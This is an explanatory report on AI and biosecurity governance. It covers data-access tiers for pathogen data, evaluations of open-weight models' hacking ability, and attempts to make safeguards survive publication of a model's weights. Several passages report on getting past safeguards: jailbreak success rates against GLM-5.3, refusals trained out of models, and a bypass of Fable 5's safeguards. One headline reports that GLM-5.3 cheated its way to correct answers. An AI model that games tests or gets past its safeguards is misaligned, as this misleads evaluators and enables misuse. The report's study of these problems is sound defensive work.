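Some advocates of stricter enforcement have focused on the most powerful models, which the exemption does not cover. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which signed an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers developing these models (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

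The weakest part of the exemption is probably that it frees developers from appointing an EU representative. A foreign developer below the threshold must still respect EU copyright law and publish a training summary, but if it does neither, officials may have nobody in the EU to contact. Formal requests went to at least twenty companies that had published no summary, which suggests that many providers neglect this duty, although the Commission has not said how many of these companies publish their weights. Requiring a representative would make these developers easier to contact, but some might exclude the EU instead, leaving the duties to European firms that use their models.

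## 2023–2026: open biological data and design tools

The American control on weights and the stricter duties in the EU's AI Act both depended mainly on how much computing was used to train a model. That measure misses many of the models that worry biosecurity specialists, because models that work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary language are often small. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out that limits on computing do little against models of this size. It also said that regulators would struggle to reach scattered, non-commercial developers, and that publishing a model's weights lets people bypass its safeguards.

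### What the tools predict and design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. ProteinMPNN does the reverse, proposing sequences that should fold into a given shape. RFdiffusion generates new shapes, such as one that should bind to a chosen spot on another protein. A drug designer might use RFdiffusion to draft a shape, ProteinMPNN to find a sequence for it and AlphaFold2 to check the result. The designer still has to make the protein in a laboratory and test whether it works.

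Genome models learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. The Arc Institute, Stanford University and their partners released Evo 2, which predicts the effects of mutations and generates new DNA sequences, in February 2025. In September 2025, King and colleagues reported using models of this kind to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) told the US government that South Korea and the United Kingdom had already approved a COVID-19 vaccine that uses computer-designed proteins. They wrote on behalf of scientists around Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develops protein design tools. They also acknowledged that the abilities that make a tool useful can make it dangerous. A model that predicts how a mutation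 changes a virus's binding to human cells could help someone develop a treatment or find a more harmful variant. A chatbot can sometimes detect bad intent in the wording of a request and refuse it, but an amino acid sequence doesn't indicate why a user entered it.

The rules on AI models covered so far barely apply to these tools. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual 6 × N × D estimate, training took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about a forty-fifth of the American threshold. Its published weights would have been exempt anyway. The EU's duties for general-purpose models probably do not cover it either, because it produces neither language nor images.

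### Why scientists publish code, weights and data

Academic developers usually post all three on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Other scientists can then check a published result, which they cannot do with only a description of the model. They can also take the model apart and build something new from it. Curtis and colleagues cite several advances that would have been impossible with a tool that ran only on its developer's server. A small academic group may have nobody to vet users year after year, and if the law required vetting, the group might withdraw the model.

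Scientists also suspect that companies use safety as a pretext for withholding models. In 2024 the journal *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code. Researchers protested in an open letter, and a Google DeepMind employee then announced that the company would release the weights within six months. The announcement made critics doubt the original reasons for withholding them. In a survey of the Rosetta community, roughly half the respondents had seen at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them, but most did not find the justifications for restricting tools credible. The organisers recruited respondents at a conference and through the consortium, so the answers may not represent biologists in general.

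### Surveys of models and safeguards

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes a dataset of more than 360 biological models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found safeguards of any kind in only about 3 per cent of them. However, many biological models do nothing that calls for a safeguard.

Epoch AI later searched academic databases and preprint servers again, used language models to pick out relevant papers and extract details, and reviewed the most important models by hand. Its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the new total at 1,196.

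For their Global Risk Index of 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified more than 1,000 AI biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced for their potential for misuse. They placed 13 in the group of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, the index covers each tool's misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability, but does not name the tools that reached the final assessment. Withholding the names avoids advertising dangerous tools but prevents outsiders from checking the scores. RAND has since begun a follow-up project, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

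### What Evo 2 left out

The Evo 2 team published its model but excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. It kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Some developers of language models filter their training data in a similar way. *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) quotes the team as wanting to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

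Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on the exclusion, said in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the model's performance on the relevant tests was effectively random. ESM3, a protein model by the company EvolutionaryScale, allows a better comparison because its developers trained versions with and without the sensitive data. The version trained without it did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses.

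Later tests found that the exclusion was not durable, because people who had Evo 2's weights could restore some of the missing ability.

If one developer leaves data out of its training set, the data stay online and other developers can still train on them. Some researchers therefore want to control the most dangerous data before they reach the open internet.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

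In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Pannu and others, *Science*) proposed such controls, and more than 100 researchers endorsed the idea. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. It sorts new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
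|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open to all |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited users with a physical security key |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause illness, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, normally inside a secure research environment |
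| BDL-4 | What makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening of users in advance, with the closest monitoring |

The higher levels mainly cover functional data, measurements that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour. Producing these data takes money and expertise, so Pannu regards them as a useful point of control.

Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write detailed rules, including which virus families and how much data fall in each level. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board or its delegates would review the most worrying experiments themselves, and scientists could appeal to an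 independent body. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. If Congress did not act soon, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, could begin with its own rules.

When the podcast's host asked whether 99 per cent of biological data would stay unrestricted, Pannu called that "a pretty good guess" but said she had no figures to support it, because nobody keeps a full record of such datasets. She thought perhaps a few dozen laboratories, or fewer, produced data in the top two levels.

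Even if the guess of 1 per cent is right, the burden could fall much more heavily on virologists. Read literally, BDL-1 includes the genome of a tomato virus. A plant scientist studying such a virus would face only light controls, but she could no longer post a new sequence for anonymous download, as virologists now routinely do.

The levels also rest on the assumption, which nobody has tested properly, that a model needs functional data to learn the most dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues make this assumption but acknowledge that several models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If that approach improves, BDL-3 and BDL-4 would restrict the wrong data. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* raises the related possibility that, because all organisms share ancestors, a model might learn some of what matters about dangerous viruses from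 open data on their distant relatives.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warned that restricting large amounts of data was impractical and more likely to hinder research. The BDL proposal largely accepts this and aims to keep restrictions narrow. Its supporters argue that existing evidence is enough to start with, and that the Board could revise the levels as better experiments are done. Their argument seems reasonable for BDL-4, where restrictions would burden few people, but is harder to defend for BDL-1.

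A compulsory scheme would also face legal objections. Forbidding a scientist to publish her own measurements looks like a prior restraint. The proposal includes deadlines and appeals, which are among the safeguards that the Ninth Circuit judges found missing from the encryption rules, but a court might still want proof that particular data are dangerous. Conditions on research grants would be easier to defend, but they would not bind a privately funded company.

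Restricted data could also raise problems under export law, because they do not count as published under the EAR. A laboratory that agrees to secrecy for national security reasons can lose the exclusion for fundamental research, and might then need a licence to show controlled data to a foreign colleague.

### Working on data without taking a copy

For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems, often in the cloud, where scientists can analyse data but cannot download it. OpenSAFELY is one such environment for health records in England. Its users submit code that runs on the records, and they never need to see the records themselves.

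Suppose a virologist in Nairobi wants to use BDL-3 data in an American computing environment to train a model that predicts which antibodies will still work against new variants of a virus. She first describes her project, and her university signs an agreement that limits how she may use the data. The operator checks her identity and purpose, and may require biosecurity training. If it approves her, she logs in with a password and a physical key and gets a virtual machine, a separate software-defined computer inside the data centre. Nothing from the internet can connect to it, and she can install only approved software.

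She then uploads her code and runs it on the data. The system records each run and may compare her behaviour with her usual pattern. When she wants to take out a graph or a table of results, a reviewer checks that it contains no patient details, dangerous sequences or instructions for making them. A trained model is a harder problem because its weights may retain what it learned from the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of weights from models trained on high-hazard data, so she would have to run hers inside the environment. Otherwise, the data controls proposed in Science would lose their benefit as soon as someone published the model.

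The operator can cut off a researcher's access the same day, just as a developer can close an account on a hosted model. But existing environments mostly handle ordinary statistics, and training a large model would need far more chips than they have. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform and users' fees to cover part of the later costs. Pannu would let universities and other institutions build environments to government standards, because many researchers dislike the ones governments have built.

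### The 2025 closure of American health databases

The NIH already controls access to people's genetic and medical data, mainly to protect their privacy. On 2 April 2025 it announced that institutions in China and the five other countries named in the Justice Department's bulk data rule would lose access two days later. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) includes Hong Kong and Macau in the ban.

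The ban covered 21 databases, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025). Yicai's *US access ban to biomedical data to hinder innovative intl cooperation projects* reported that they included dbGaP, which links people's genes to their traits and illnesses, and AnVIL, a cloud platform for analysing genetic data. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). American and European scientists with collaborators in the six countries had to stop joint work that used the databases.

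The closure of AnVIL shows that the NIH did not treat a cloud environment as a sufficient safeguard for users in these countries. Unlike the deemed-export rule, the restriction depends on where an institution is, so its wording does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works at a university in Berlin.

In September 2025 the NIH set common standards for repositories that use federal employees, or partners who do, to review each request before granting access. It phased the standards in by 25 February 2026 (NIH, 2025). The NIH has also restricted the use of its controlled data in generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing security measures NIH controlled access data*. In December 2025 the agency proposed a wider policy on controlled access (Federal Register, 2025).

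These measures may protect Americans' genetic privacy from foreign governments, but they would be a poor model for pathogen data. Pannu is mainly concerned about extremist groups and lone attackers, and a ban on six countries does not stop attackers elsewhere. She argues that governments have little reason to build pandemic weapons because they could not protect their own people without vaccinating them first. That argument is not conclusive, since the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon during the Cold War. Even so, checking each user's identity and purpose fits the threat better than checking where the user's employer is located.

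### Copies abroad and the next outbreak

Large public collections of genetic sequences in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their contents daily, and laboratories around the world keep local copies. If the United States closed its collection, the same files would remain on servers in Britain and Japan. The BDL proposal therefore exempts existing data.

New data could also become public despite the restrictions, because a laboratory in another country can run a similar experiment and publish results that an American laboratory may not. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The United States could still achieve something by acting first, since American laboratories generate most of the data in the higher levels, according to PodRocket's *Why Data Governance Is the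 Key to AI Biosecurity*, the notes to an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield. That advantage will shrink as automated laboratories spread.

Restrictions also conflict with the long effort to get countries to share more biological data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and fighting epidemics. In January 2020 a Chinese researcher published the genome of the new coronavirus without asking his government, and work on tests and vaccines began at once. A rule requiring permission might have delayed this work by days or weeks.

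Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) tests this proposal against the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone would have had to declare the exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The exception might also be too narrow. In 2020 vaccine designers knew which protein to target because others had spent years studying the original SARS virus, which was no longer circulating. An exception limited to the pathogen causing the outbreak might not have opened the SARS data.

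### Who could approve a researcher in another country

A virologist in Nairobi depends on an American operator's opinion of her university for access. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for logins from unexpected countries, which could flag her when she works on a field trip abroad. Security keys, training and computing cost a poor laboratory as much as they cost a rich one. She may need a foreign institution's permission to study the combined data even if she sequenced some of the viruses herself.

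Open access has not benefited all countries equally. Wellcome, a British research charity, warns that openness can reinforce inequalities because the groups with the most computing power gain the most from free data. *AI's large looting models*, by the campaign group ETC Group, accuses developers of turning other countries' biodiversity into private digital assets without consent or a share of the benefits. Governments are discussing rules on access and benefits at the WHO and under the Convention on Biological Diversity. A country that receives nothing in return may stop contributing data, whether the database is open or closed.

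Even within the United States, researchers face incompatible access requirements at different repositories. Judd (2026) proposes linking the repositories through a common system of managed access and replacing their separate contracts with one data-use agreement. Each repository could keep its own data.

No international body can do this across borders. The Pathogen Data Board would be American, and the NIH's reviewers are American officials. The Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on biological materials, does not vet individual scientists. A Kenyan authority could check the virologist's identity and laboratory more easily than an official in Maryland, but no agreement obliges an American repository to accept its decision. She would need a new approval from each country whose data she wanted to use. Under a ban like the NIH's, she could lose an approval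 because of where her university is, even if Kenya had vetted her carefully.

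## 2025–2026: what tests of open models show about dangerous capabilities

When BIS wrote its January 2025 control on model weights, it relied on the judgement that the best closed models were ahead of any that people could download. Government institutes and private researchers have since tried to measure that lead in months. They have also tested whether developers can build in limits that still hold once anyone can alter the model.

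### Counting the months

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index. In May 2026, for each day since 1 January, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. That date was, on average, four months earlier. A similar analysis in October 2025 found an average gap of three months for the period since January 2023.

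The measured lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI resampled its test scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. A rule like this is generous to open models because it can count two such models as level even though the open one scored lower. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

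The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields and judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI uses a method from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 per cent of the time if DeepSeek V4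 Pro solves it half the time.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. It compares models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which range in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The second puts the model inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where it must complete a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours.

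GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found gaps of six to ten months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the same model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2 across all fields. GPT-5.2 was six months older.

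| Evaluator | Open model | What it tested | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available each day | Many benchmarks, mostly public | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, some tests kept private | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
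| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All fields | 6 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The table gives two lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, five months and eight months, while DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only two months. CAISI attributed the gap between its estimate and DeepSeek's to the choice of tests. The model did nearly as well as its American rivals on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, but it scored 44 per cent on a software test that CAISI had never published, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

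*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests can overstate the lag, because researchers often keep a test private by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. This problem probably doesn't explain the longer lag CAISI found, since CAISI ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's weights on its own rented machines and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

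Results also depend on the kind of task, because a model may know each technique in an attack and still lose track of a plan that needs dozens of them in order. When a model stalls in the simulated network, AISI says it cannot tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long task. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

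All of these studies date a closed model from its release. Developers sometimes withhold their best models for months, so Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. The release date is still the relevant one for a defender who can't use an unreleased model.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI's comparison was out of date within weeks, because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

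Moonshot offered its next model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it before the weights were due and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported an overall score of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, against 76.2 per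 cent for the best American models.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had measured about 21 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have run the test differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable. If the comparison holds, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview's score within about five months. By then, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached 78 per cent. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's separate index of cyber tests and found GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

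Commercial tests of the newest open models give a mixed picture:

- Irregular, a security firm, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. It completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).
- In Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the Israeli company A Security reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws planted in practice websites, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.
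- Vals, which tests AI models, had DeepSeek complete 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated company networks, against 81 per cent for a cyber model that OpenAI supplies only to trusted partners (The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*).

A Security's test, in which open models showed no apparent lag, left out much of the planning on which they did worst in AISI's tests. Its system had already split the job among four agents and told each where to look. The comparison also included no Anthropic model. When Irregular hid flaws in existing open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, so a good score on that test may be a poor guide to how the model handles software it has never seen. Closed models also draw on remembered code. A Security built its websites for the test,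 so memory can't explain its result.

Differences in price complicate the idea that open models lag behind closed ones. An attempt at AISI's network attack test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if the model sometimes succeeds, rather than always getting stuck at the same step.

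### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

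The difference between two estimates in the table can determine whether a hospital fixes a flaw before attackers can use an open model to exploit it. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in the software of a hospital scanner in March. The manufacturer needs two months to write and test a fix, and the hospital needs another three before it can take the scanner out of service and install the fix in August. If an open model that can find and exploit the same flaw appears seven months after the closed one, in October, the scanner is already safe. If it appears after four months, in July, attackers have a month to exploit the flaw.

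Firefox's developers publish changes to its source code before the update reaches users, so anyone who reads a fix may also be able to work out the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI researchers had GLM-5.3 analyze the changes for six Firefox releases. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it produced working attacks that needed one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. For flaws of this kind, the important delay is between publishing a fix and installing it, and giving defenders a head start with a closed model does little to shorten it.

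Defenders use open models too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while OpenAI's agents were breaking into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the group SaferAI, replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems right about hospitals. Delangue's argument better fits large software companies, which can fix a flaw once for all their users.

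### Which safeguards survive publication

The refusals that a developer trains into a hosted model are the only safeguards that come with its weights, and AISI says that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

These refusals can be patchy even before anyone tampers with the models. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, including when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without a stated malicious purpose. Security researchers do the same work legitimately, so a model that refused it would be useless to many defenders. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models in the test but much more often than American ones.

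Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Irregular's tests support their finding, as it saw no refusals in its scenarios. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and strengthen the model's defences. Better refusals would have done little to stop a determined attacker, who can run a private copy and train the refusals away.

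That makes a test of the published model's refusals a poor guide to what people who download it will be able to do. OpenAI tried to address this problem in August 2025, before it published two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with practice on puzzles that security students use. They then compared the altered versions with other models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

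The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. The altered model was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models, but did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish gpt-oss.

This is a better test than checking whether the model refuses, because it assumes the refusals will be removed. It still gives only a lower limit on what others might achieve. After publication, someone may find a better training method or connect the model to tools that did not exist in 2025, and OpenAI can't take the weights back to repeat the test. The comparison with o3 is also dated. By January 2026 the open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so a developer could no longer expect its best open model to pass just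 by being weaker than o3.

### Models that never learned the dangerous part

Refusal training teaches a model not to answer but leaves the knowledge in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested keeping the knowledge out instead. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, they used a list of terms to flag documents that might bear on biological weapons, used a second program to check those documents more closely, and removed the ones that failed. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

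The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training, including methods designed to resist tampering, failed more than ten times sooner.

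This is the best evidence so far that a limit on a model's abilities can survive publication, but filtering limits only what the model learns in training. A filtered model could still use the missing information when researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Filtering therefore hinders an attacker who already has the right documents less than the test scores suggest. The models were also small. By the usual estimate, training one took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, some 400 times fewer than Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A larger model might infer more of the missing information from the ordinary biology in its training data, and nobody has published the same comparison at that scale. Evo 2's developers left viral genomes out of its training data for similar reasons, and others later restored some of the missing ability.

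Filtering training data would probably work less well for hacking than for biology. A biologist can do most of her work without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous, but a programmer who fixes security flaws needs to understand how attackers exploit them. A model trained without that knowledge would be worse at repairing software. Some Chinese developers have nonetheless begun to reduce their models' cyber abilities.

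### Novices in a laboratory

Test questions do not show whether a model helps anyone do harm. For biology, the most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic material.

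Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. People with models did better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that having a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

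The trial therefore rules out a very large effect in this setting, but not a doubling. It is good evidence that a chatbot's high score on biology questions does not translate directly into laboratory skill for its users. But it could hardly have detected a modest improvement in completing the whole sequence, because so few people in either group finished. It also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who may need help with only one step.

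The trial used models from mid-2025. Open models reached roughly that level by early 2026, so the trial gives some reassurance about the open models of that time, but not about GLM-5.3 or the closed models that open models are likely to match in 2027. No comparable trial has tested 2026 models.

### Attackers' use of open and hosted models

For hacking, evidence of misuse comes from real incidents. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that attackers had used a DeepSeek model. Attackers can use such a model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could close their account, or run it on their own machines, where no provider can cut them off. If they run it themselves, no provider has records of the use, and investigators learn of the model only if the attackers leave traces of it. Counts of known incidents will therefore tend to understate the misuse of open models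 relative to hosted ones.

Attackers have also used hosted models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned victims, none of which the developer of a downloaded model could have done. By then, the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

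Attackers can also steal access to hosted models. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used keys stolen from Microsoft customers to produce harmful images with hosted OpenAI models. A stolen key works only until its owner or the provider cancels it. Stolen weights would be as useful to a thief as published ones, but stealing them takes far more skill than downloading a published model.

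### How much an open model adds

The NTIA measures marginal risk by what publication adds to what people could already do, and this differs between the two fields. In biology, the laboratory trial compared models directly with ordinary internet search and found at most a modest benefit for beginners. An open model also lets people avoid monitoring and refusals, which matters to someone who fears detection, but it doesn't supply the practical skill that most participants lacked. Evidence of a large marginal risk is weak for the open models of 2025 and mostly missing for those of late 2026.

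The case is stronger for hacking. A search engine would have found the published Firefox fixes but would not have written the attacks. Using the attacks requires no laboratory, and a cheap model can make many attempts. Open models are usually several months behind hosted ones, and a state with its own skilled hackers may gain little from them. A criminal group without such hackers gains more, because no provider can monitor its use of the model or withdraw it.

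The risk added by releasing an open model depends on how well hosted models are guarded. If a criminal can easily bypass the safeguards on a hosted model that is six months more advanced, publishing the weaker one changes little. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of open ones, even if the open models stay the same. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, similarly concludes from DeepSeek's low price and good results that restrictions on closed cyber models may achieve less than their developers expected.

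## June and July 2026: the US order that treated using a hosted model as an export

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies since 2009 that remote use of an American server was generally not an export, so the requirement depended on a new reading of the law.

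### From voluntary review to a worldwide shutdown

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. According to Mondaq, developers could give the government access to a new model before release, and officials would have up to 30 days to check it for dangerous cyber abilities and other threats to national security. Taking part was voluntary, and the order expressly did not create a licence or permit. Agencies still had to decide which models it covered.

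Anthropic let officials test its next model in the weeks before launch. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos 5, its most capable model, with added safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement also covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States.

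Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The administration acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Officials considered the bypass serious, while Anthropic considered it narrow.

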